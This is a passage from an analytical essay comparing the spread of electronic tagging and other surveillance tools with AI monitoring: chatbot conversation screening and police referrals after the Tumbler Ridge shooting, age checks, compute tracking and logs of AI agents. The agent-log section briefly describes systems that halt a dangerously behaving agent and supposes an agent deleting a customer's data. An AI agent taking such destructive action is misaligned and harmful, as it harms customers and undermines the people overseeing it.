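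On 12 November, McWhinney (2026) revealed in *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* that police had tracked one of their own officers, whom they suspected of a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim, and had tracked the victim too. Raul Campillo, a councilmember and former prosecutor who had long supported the cameras, demanded their suspension (*Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras*, La Prensa San Diego, 2026). Four days later the council voted 7–0 to end the programme, and nearly all officers lost access the next day.

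San Diego has removed two camera networks in about six years. The council's open approval in 2023 did not prevent misuse, but it meant councillors could vote to end the programme.

### Contact tracing in Singapore

In 2020, Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, a COVID-19 contact-tracing system, and promised to use the data only against the virus. Tan (2021) then told Parliament that the police could already obtain the data for criminal investigations, because their general powers covered any data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Four days later, the government admitted its "error" in not having said so (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021).

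In February 2021 Singapore passed a law that let police use Covid contact-tracing data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime. They include murder, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty, according to Smart Nation Singapore. Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) correctly describes the law as allowing police access. The law broke the original promise, but it also narrowed the access police had before it passed.

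The police seem to have made little use of the data. Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* says that they had requested it once, for a murder in May 2020, and had not used it in an investigation since. The damage was mainly to trust, since people had joined on the understanding that the police would never use their data.

### Plate readers in Illinois

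Illinois limited what license plate data collected in the state could be used for, but police elsewhere searched the data anyway. Before using it, an outside agency must promise in writing not to use it to enforce other states' laws on abortion or immigration (NPR Illinois, *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*, 2025).

In 2025 it emerged that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across 6,809 networks, some of them in Illinois, to find one woman. The reason in the search log, which EFF reproduces, was "had an abortion, search for female". Flock told ABC7 Chicago, in *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*, that the family had requested the search in a missing-person case and that no charges followed. That account is hard to reconcile with the logged reason. A state audit also found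 262 searches related to immigration, according to Illinois Times.

Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) reports that the police chief in Mount Prospect, one of the Illinois suburbs whose data the Texas office searched, said he hadn't known his department had opted in to sharing. The law relied on police departments to control access to their cameras, and at least one department didn't know who had access.

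Flock then blocked outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. This should work better than a written promise, but it doesn't stop police in those states from running searches for outside agencies, as local police had already done for ICE.

### Tracking by partners

Individuals repurpose monitoring tools too. The term "coercive control" also refers to a pattern of domestic abuse in which someone dominates a partner's daily life through threats, isolation and surveillance. An app that shows parents where their children are can show an abuser where a partner is, with no change to the software.

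In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues tried to measure the supply of such apps. They searched the web and app stores for terms an abuser might use, then used machine learning to help pick out the apps that could be dangerous. They found several hundred. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps with a legitimate purpose such as child safety or finding a lost phone. Some developers of dual-use apps advertised them for spying on partners. The anti-spyware tools the researchers tested did not flag the dual-use apps as a threat.

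The study shows that the tools are easy to find, but not how many people use them in this way. Police records give a little evidence of this. In 2022 the news site Motherboard asked dozens of large American police departments for reports from an eight-month period that mentioned AirTags, Apple's small trackers for keys and bags. Eight departments supplied 150 reports. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because she had received a phone alert that someone else's AirTag was moving with her. Of these women, 25 suspected a particular man, such as a former partner.

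These numbers can't give a rate of abuse either, because they leave out everyone who never noticed a tracker or never called the police, and they come from the few departments that answered. They do show that the warnings Apple built into the product alerted some victims.

No official has to approve this kind of spread, so rules on how agencies use data cannot stop it. Courts can punish the abuser afterwards under stalking laws. Product design can help earlier, but an abuser who owns the account or knows the victim's password can get around many of the protections.

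### Tools that stayed limited

Apple and Google released a system for COVID-19 contact tracing in 2020. Phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth, changed their own codes every few minutes and stored the ones they received. If someone tested positive and agreed to share the result, a server sent that person's codes to other phones, which checked them against the codes they had stored. The system didn't collect locations or give any central body a list of who had met whom. In Singapore, people who tested positive uploaded their contact records to the government, which could identify phones that had been near theirs.

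Even with a warrant, police could not have obtained contact records from the Apple–Google server, because it held none. For the same reason, health officials could not see chains of infection. In 2021 researchers also found a privacy flaw in Android phones, which were copying some of the codes into system logs that certain pre-installed apps could read.

The polygraph, or lie detector, shows that a law can reduce the use of a tool that is still usable. American employers had widely used it to screen job applicants, despite weak evidence that it worked for this. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. It exempted government employers, some security and drug companies, and certain investigations of theft. Applicants know when an employer asks them to take a test, so violations are much easier to spot than secret searches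 of a database.

The US census has been less confidential than its reputation suggests. In 1942 Congress suspended the protection of census records for war purposes. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau had already supplied neighbourhood-level counts that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

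The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and later laws tightened the confidentiality rules. A 1962 law protected the copies of census forms that businesses kept, after the Supreme Court had let a regulator demand them. The rules cover individual answers but not statistics about groups, so the bureau acted lawfully when it gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal area in the early 2000s.

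### What separates the tools that spread

| Tool | Who held the data | Did the law bar other uses? | Could the tool serve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police DNA databases | Police and governments | Partly, but legislators loosened the rules | Yes |
| TraceTogether | Phones, then the government after a positive test | Only partly, from 2021 | Yes |
| San Diego's first streetlights | Supplier and city | No specific bar | Yes |
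| Illinois plate readers | Supplier and local police | Yes, for abortion and immigration | Yes, until Flock blocked outside searches |
| Family-location apps and item trackers | Supplier and account holder | Stalking laws often applied | Yes |
| Apple–Google system | Each user's phone | Varied by country | Hardly |
| Polygraph | Employer or examiner | From 1988, for most private employers | Yes |
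| US census | Government | Yes, except from 1942 to 1947 | Yes |

The first five tools spread, though authorities later cut some of them back. All five left data with an organisation or person who could use it for something else. The census did too, but its data wasn't regularly used for other purposes, so central storage doesn't always lead to such use. A legislature can still allow it later, as Congress did in 1942.

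A legal bar helped in some cases and failed in others. The polygraph ban worked because it covered an act that people could see. The Illinois rule relied on strangers to make an honest promise before a search, and hardly anyone checked the searches. Singapore had only a promise at first, and the police's general powers overrode it.

The two contact-tracing systems make the most useful comparison because they had the same purpose and appeared within months of each other. Singapore's government could give contact records to the police, while the Apple–Google server had none. But this is only one pair, and Singapore's police asked for data just once, so many countries with a similar central system might never have had a request.

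These eight cases can show that spread is not inevitable and that each kind of limit can fail, but not how often tools spread or which limit matters most. Five of the eight spread, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The sample is also not random, since people remember the polygraph law and the San Diego streetlights because of what happened to them.

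## What does AI monitoring record about people, and is it already widening?

Companies and governments run or are building four kinds of AI monitoring: screening people's conversations with chatbots, checking users' ages and identities, tracking who uses large amounts of computing power, and logging the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision). The screening of conversations has clearly widened since 2025. Age checks and American controls on computing power have widened too, but there is very little public evidence about the logs.

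| System | People it covers | What it can store | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation screening | Everyone who uses the chatbot | Flagged conversations, account details, reviewers' decisions | Software, then company staff | A ban, a notice to a parent, a report to the police |
| Age and identity checks | Users, and developers who want the most advanced models | An estimated age, sometimes a selfie or identity document | Mostly software | A restricted version, or no access |
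| Compute monitoring | Companies that rent or own AI chips | The customer's identity, how much computing they use, where the chips are | Cloud and chip companies, and governments | Refusal of service, or a need for a licence |
| Logs of AI agents | Staff who give the agents work | Instructions, actions, times, files opened or changed | The employer | Stopping the agent, and possibly questions for the employee |

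### How OpenAI screens conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens ChatGPT. Software looks for signs of rule-breaking in what people write and how they behave. Some of it compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material, and some uses AI models to interpret text. When the software flags something, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against set criteria. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, it refers the case to the police.

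A court must order a defendant's tag, but OpenAI screens anyone who uses ChatGPT. Users can appeal against a ban only to OpenAI, and winning would not take back any information the police had already received.

AI companies store the conversations themselves whether or not anyone flags them, because users expect to find their old chats, and the stored chats can then be used for other purposes. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. Companies can also keep a conversation longer if it is flagged. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its chatbot Claude was to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety software for up to seven.

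Most of the reports OpenAI sends to outside bodies concern child abuse. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 of these in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. An earlier OpenAI report says they may contain the illegal material and information about the user, and that the centre reviews them and passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same user. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it. Reports about planned violence are far rarer, and OpenAI mostly sets its own rules for making them.

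### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government from two McGill University researchers, reports that OpenAI's software flagged a user's conversations several times in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold for doing so. OpenAI closed her account and told nobody outside the company.

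O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Staff had reviewed the account for rule violations and for possible referral to the police, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the ban, the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. OpenAI discovered that account once her name was public and then gave it to the police.

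OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals before the shooting, according to the letter, which is dated 26 February and says that the criteria were revised "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the older rule, as Gizmodo describes it, reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The revised criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but a user can meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it came across the account now.

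If the new criteria would have caught the account, OpenAI might have prevented the shooting by rechecking its old bans when it changed the rules. The letter mentions no such check. Rechecking every old ban would also have been intrusive, because it would have meant reviewing many people who had done nothing since.

After the shooting, government pressure led OpenAI to make further promises. The Logic reports that Solomon demanded details of AI companies' safety procedures and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to legislate. Four ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later the company promised to set up a direct contact for the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violence. It also agreed to work with the government on tightening its referral process.

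Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's June 2025 decision was reasonable, because they have not seen the conversations. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is contesting the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

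It would also help to know how many other people OpenAI had banned over similar conversations. The decision not to call the police looks bad if there were ten, but if there were ten thousand and only one of them went on to hurt anyone, the reviewers had very little evidence to act on.

### What OpenAI now sends to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. It also did not say which countries' police received them or how many led to an arrest.

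OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. (These details come from the BBC by way of a Kyrgyz news site, which Rijo cites.)

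If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer's lawyer says that the farmer is not guilty, and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not what ChatGPT replied. Without the replies, police could mistake someone writing a story with the chatbot's help for someone planning a murder.

Police and other authorities also ask OpenAI for data, and they are doing so more often. The table compares the requests OpenAI reported for the second half of 2025 with those for the first half of 2026.

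| Type of request | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 309 | 794 |

The total rose about 2.6 times in six months. ChatGPT also gained users, but surely not that quickly. OpenAI doesn't always comply. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only 1 of the 10 emergency requests.

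These requests can widen the uses of stored conversations without any change in OpenAI's own rules. A referral has to concern a risk of harm to others, but investigators with the right legal papers can request a conversation in a fraud or drugs case. Singapore's police similarly had access to contact-tracing records through their general powers. Still, a few hundred requests is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

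OpenAI has also added new consequences. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Earlier that year, OpenAI had improved ChatGPT's ability to detect warning signs that emerge gradually over a long conversation, and it says such signs can also appear across several conversations.

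Screening covered every ChatGPT user from early on, so the number of people screened had little room to grow except as ChatGPT gained users. Screening has mainly become more intensive. The system looks at longer stretches of what people write, and there are more rules and penalties. OpenAI can also now make referrals on less explicit evidence. It announced most of these changes publicly, so they are hard to call function creep. But it revised its referral criteria months before it explained the change to Canadian ministers, and users had no vote on any of the changes.

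OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless people if the threat it screens for is rare enough. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. If the software flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else, it flags 900 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

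The software would correctly flag 900 people, but it would also flag about 100,000 who were not planning anything, which is 0.01% of nearly a billion. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Engineers call the share of flags that are correct the system's precision, and part of OpenAI's (2026) documentation for its child-abuse image detector covers measuring precision in live use.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If one user in 10,000 were planning violence, the same software would produce 90,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

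Human review can remove most false alarms before they reach the police. Suppose strict reviewers refer 90% of the real planners they see and 1% of the harmless people, while looser reviewers, who worry more about missing someone, refer 95% and 5%.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | About 100,000 |
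| Referred by strict reviewers | 810 | About 1,000 |
| Referred by looser reviewers | 855 | About 5,000 |

With strict review, about 45% of referrals concern a real planner. Loosening the criteria catches 45 more planners but sends the police to 4,000 more harmless people, or about 89 for each extra planner. Some people would accept that, given the harm a mass shooting does to a town. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on whether a referral leads to a polite visit or to 54 days in custody.

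Reviewing 100,900 cases at 15 minutes each would take only about 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 full-time staff for a year. But in each case a stranger would read a private conversation, and most of the people whose conversations were read would probably never find out.

The example is also more favorable to the software than real use would be. It assumes one check per person, but a company screens the same people repeatedly. If the software ran a new check every month, with independent errors at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 million people over a year. Reviewers are also likely to struggle with the same cases as the software, because a violent fantasy and a violent plan can look much the same in writing.

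At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, less than half the number that the strict reviewers make in the example. So the company is not reporting everyone who writes something alarming. But we can't tell from this count how many of the referrals were right, or how many dangerous people the company missed.

### Canada's proposed law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes the bill's provisions on reporting users to the police as a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and says it is uncertain whether existing law required OpenAI to report the shooter.

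The bill would not create such a duty, but companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, Canada's national police. British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but criticised it for leaving this requirement out, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

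The bill would also require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation and direct the user to human support if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that companies would not have to proactively monitor for all harmful content. But software would have to recognise these conversations before the service could interrupt them, so in practice companies would have to do a good deal of automated screening. The chatbot could do this screening within the conversation, without keeping a separate record or showing the text to staff, so the duty wouldn't necessarily lead to more surveillance.

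The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that companies will suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Companies could also become too quick to refer users to police to protect themselves. OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised, while a wrongful referral usually attracts much less attention.

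The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and Marc Miller, the minister responsible, is open to amending it. So far, Canadian ministers have obtained promises from OpenAI, but Parliament has not required any AI company to report more people.

### Checking users' ages and identities

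On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). It starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers, Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

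To find teenagers, the system must also estimate adults' ages. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said the estimate drew on how long an account had existed, when the person was usually active, how they used ChatGPT and what age they gave. Adults mistaken for teenagers could regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside identity-checking company. Such a mistake is much less serious than a referral to the police, but it still gives adults a reason to share a picture of their face.

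Teenagers also face closer supervision than adults. Under the October changes, ChatGPT limits what it tells them about weapons even when a question looks harmless. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and staff see possible signs of acute distress. Many parents would want to know, but a teenager who has trouble at home might reasonably prefer that they didn't, and might stop confiding in the chatbot or find another one.

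This expands the scope of monitoring, since data about when and how people use ChatGPT is now also used to guess their age. The expansion is public, and most people would support its purpose.

Since April 2025, to stop misuse, OpenAI has asked developer organisations that want certain advanced models to verify themselves with an individual's government-issued ID. Ordinary ChatGPT users do not need to do this.

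The Canadian bill would bar children under 16 from having social media accounts, except on services that win an exemption, but would not set a minimum age for chatbots. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, has asked MPs to rethink the age-checking scheme, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

### Tracking computing power

Compute monitoring means tracking who uses large amounts of AI computing power, where, and for what kind of work. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, so governments can track them more easily than software.

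Cloud companies rent out chips over the internet. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, similar to the checks banks make on new customers. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and the internet addresses that customers connected from. They would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

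Chip-location reporting shows where the hardware is. One method times a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, which puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind for customers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for advanced chips sold abroad.

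An ankle tag shows where its wearer is. A chip's location reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life, because chips usually sit in data centres. Customer checks reveal more, but mostly about companies. Neither chip location tracking nor customer checks need to record what a customer's users say or what its models output.

The United States extended its controls on advanced AI chips in November 2026. Earlier rules mainly restricted where the chips could be sent, and Chinese AI companies got around them by renting chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that since 19 November the chips have needed a licence if they are used in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects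 the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

The rule widens scope and population, because the government now controls remote use as well as shipments, and many more data centres have to consider who their customers are. Intensity probably rises too, because an operator can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows which customers are Chinese companies and how much computing they use. Some operators will presumably have to investigate who owns a customer with an address in Singapore or Dubai. But the government published the rule and its purpose, and the rule doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations.

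### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The government's use of export controls in June 2026 looks more like function creep. That month an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

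Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from particular foreign buyers. Deciding which models an American company may offer is a much larger power. The government used that power while officially denying that it was licensing models, which fits Koops's idea of an unacknowledged change of purpose. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

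Two points count against calling it creep. The withdrawal was easy to notice, since customers lost access to the models and the press covered it. A government that believes a model is dangerous may also have to act within days, while a new law would take months or years. Even so, Congress had not decided that the Commerce Department should have this power over models, and without more information outsiders can't tell when the department would use it again.

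The government gained influence over AI models and the companies that make them in this episode, but there is no public evidence that it received any new records about individual users. An increase in government power over AI is not necessarily an increase in surveillance.

### Logs that also record the staff

Companies log what their AI agents do so they can catch mistakes and stop an agent that behaves dangerously. OpenAI's *Control Room*, for example, describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

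An agent usually works on somebody's instructions, so a useful log also records information about that person. If an engineer asks an agent at 11 p.m. to fix a fault she introduced that morning, the log may contain her name, the time, her request and the files involved. Over several months, such logs could show what hours she works, how often she makes mistakes and which questions she would rather not ask her manager.

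The safety case for keeping these records is strong. If an agent deletes a customer's data, investigators need to see its instructions to find out whether someone told it to do so. But a manager could use the same details to rank engineers or find a reason to dismiss one.

There is no good public evidence that employers have started using agent logs in this way. The monitored population has probably grown because more people now work with agents, and the logs get longer as agents take on longer tasks. It is much harder to find out whether the scope has changed, because a company can search its own logs without telling anyone. The first solid evidence may come from employment tribunals, if employers begin to cite the logs when they dismiss people.

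## How far does the comparison between tagging and AI monitoring hold?

The comparison works best for conversation screening and for the logs that employers keep on AI agents. It works much less well for compute monitoring, which mostly watches companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Someone who argues from tagging to AI monitoring needs four premises to reach the conclusion:

1. Tagging grew in scope, population and intensity after authorities introduced it.
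2. Certain features of tagging, such as the low cost of adding another person, caused much of that growth.
3. AI monitoring has the same features.
4. AI monitoring has no other features that would hold it back.
5. So AI monitoring will probably grow in the same way.

Tagging expanded in the United States, England and Wales, and South Korea, but Germany tags very few people, and some American counties have stopped using it. People also choose tagging as a comparison because it grew. Someone who started from the lie detector, which Congress barred most private employers from using in 1988, could argue just as neatly that monitoring shrinks.

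Premise 2 is less certain, because full prisons are the best-supported cause of the recent growth of tagging in England and Wales, and AI monitoring has no equivalent to a shortage of cells. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, however, is an obvious counterpart to the murder that led South Korea to extend its tagging law within weeks. The evidence that low prices or suppliers' profits drove the growth of tagging was weaker, so finding them in AI monitoring supports the comparison less than it seems to.

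### Point by point

The table compares the features that matter for premises 3 and 4.

| Feature | Tagging | Screening and identity checks | Compute monitoring | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is watched | A person's body or location | An account and what its user writes | Chips, data centres and their customers | A model's actions and the staff who instruct it |
| What monitoring can replace | Custody | Refusing people access | A ban on selling or renting chips | Closer human supervision |
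| Cost of one more subject | About £13 a day in England, $0.96 for ICE's app | Almost nothing until a person has to review a case | A customer check or an inspection | Mostly storage |
| Political voice of those watched | Weak | Many voters, poorly organised | Strong | Depends on unions and employment law |
| Pressure after incidents | Strong | Strong | Little so far | Little so far |
| Suppliers' interests | More tags, more income | A cost to chatbot companies, income for identity checkers | Cloud companies sell privacy | Software companies can sell logging tools |
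| Ease of removal | Officials must agree | Users can leave, but records may remain | Rules are easier to undo than hardware | The employer decides |

The main defence of tagging is that the wearer would otherwise be in jail, which was true of about half the people tagged in Cook County. That defence rarely applies to screening AI conversations, since most ChatGPT users would otherwise use a chatbot without screening. It would apply if a company refused to release a model without screening. Outsiders would need to know what the company would have done if screening had not been available, just as they need to know whether a judge would have jailed someone if tagging had not been available.

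The low cost of adding each person makes it easier for AI monitoring to grow. Virginia's phone app spread much faster than its ankle tags, and screening another chatbot user costs even less than adding someone to the app. But someone has to deal with the alerts, and the authorities in England already struggle to follow up those from tags. A chatbot company could have the same problem if its software flags far more conversations than its staff can sensibly judge.

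People on tags have little political influence, whereas chatbot users include a large share of the electorate. San Diego's plate readers recorded ordinary drivers, and the council ended the programme four days after a report of misuse. Chatbot users could react just as angrily to a scandal. Without one, users usually don't know when a stranger has read their conversations, so they are unlikely to complain.

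The companies that compute monitoring covers know what they stand to lose. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Cloud companies also have a commercial reason to resist. Lennart Heim, a researcher who favours compute monitoring, points out in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that Netflix runs on Amazon's computers although Amazon sells a rival video service. Netflix can do this because Amazon doesn't see what Netflix does on those computers.

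GEO Group earns more when ICE uses more ankle monitors, but OpenAI has to pay for its own screening. AI companies may still gain from some kinds of monitoring, since a leading company could benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* discloses that OpenAI employs several of the 19 people who wrote a major report on compute, though this is not evidence that self-interest shaped the report.

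A chatbot user can avoid further monitoring by closing the account, whereas a tagged person who cuts the strap commits a breach. Some AI monitoring systems would be harder to remove entirely than others. A company can switch off screening software in a day, but a location check built into a chip could last as long as the chip.

### How a first step can make a second likelier

A resemblance to tagging doesn't explain why AI monitoring would expand. The American law professor Eugene Volokh offers some explanations in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. Being able to draw a clear line between the two decisions doesn't help, because other people will choose where to draw it.

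A first step can make the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent storage, and 60% want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with both features therefore gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for limited cameras gets the same 42% plus 14% from people who want only limited cameras, so it passes. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs very little, and 60% vote for it. The people who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring about the outcome they most opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

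Information can also make a later policy easier to carry out. Volokh's main example is a gun register, which the police could use to decide whose homes to search if a government later banned guns. ICE's phone app similarly gave the agency a ready-made list of people to move to ankle monitors. Conversation screening has the same kind of weakness, because a company that already has the stored chats, the software and the reviewers can start looking for another kind of behaviour without building a new system.

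Volokh's "enforcement need" mechanism fits AI monitoring particularly well. Some people who dislike a rule dislike seeing others flout it even more, so evasion wins support for stricter enforcement. Volokh wrote in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Evasion strengthened the case for GPS over ICE's phone app, and for extending American chip controls to rented chips. It also led OpenAI, after Tumbler Ridge, to promise to get better at catching banned users who return, which it could do most reliably by checking everyone's identity.

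A first step can also change attitudes. Few people have time to work out how far police powers should go, so many reasonably treat existing law as a sign of what is acceptable. Volokh notes that when Congress debated internet tracking after the September 2001 attacks, both sides mostly took for granted that the police could record the phone numbers people dialled, because the Supreme Court had allowed it two decades earlier. Similarly, judges in Massachusetts let police search tag data without a warrant, partly because the wearer knew that the tag was recording him. After years of having their chatbot conversations screened, users may expect less privacy, and courts may then give them less.

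The table gives Volokh's other main mechanisms, with the closest match for each.

| Mechanism | How it works | Tagging | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Treating similar cases differently starts to look unfair | South Korea's lengthening list of offences | A company that reports planned violence may face demands to report other dangers |
| Small changes | Each step seems too minor to fight | England and Wales added one group after another through separate schemes | OpenAI changed its referral criteria, its detection of warning signs and its penalties separately |
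| Political power | The first step creates supporters for the next, or weakens opponents | Contractors gain income, and wearers may be too ashamed to speak out | Identity-checking companies gain customers |
| Momentum | One victory makes a movement look strong | No clear example | Canadian ministers won promises from OpenAI, then introduced a bill |
| Mistaken credit | People credit a measure with an improvement that had another cause | Spain's perfect record for people released on tags probably reflects careful selection | OpenAI cites disrupted plots without saying how many referrals were mistaken |

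These matches are suggestive at best. Fairness could explain why South Korea kept adding offences, but so could anger about a murder. Volokh's voters are invented, and he calls for historical and statistical research to test his ideas. He also doesn't think people should refuse every first step. Creating a police force carries some risk of a police state, and societies sensibly accept that risk.

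### A tag for everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what monitoring everybody might look like. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, civilisation could not survive, and the threat of punishment would not stop people willing to die.

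A state would have to catch these people while they were still preparing. To show what that could involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a more advanced successor to devices such as the ankle tag. Everyone wears it around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI software, which passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

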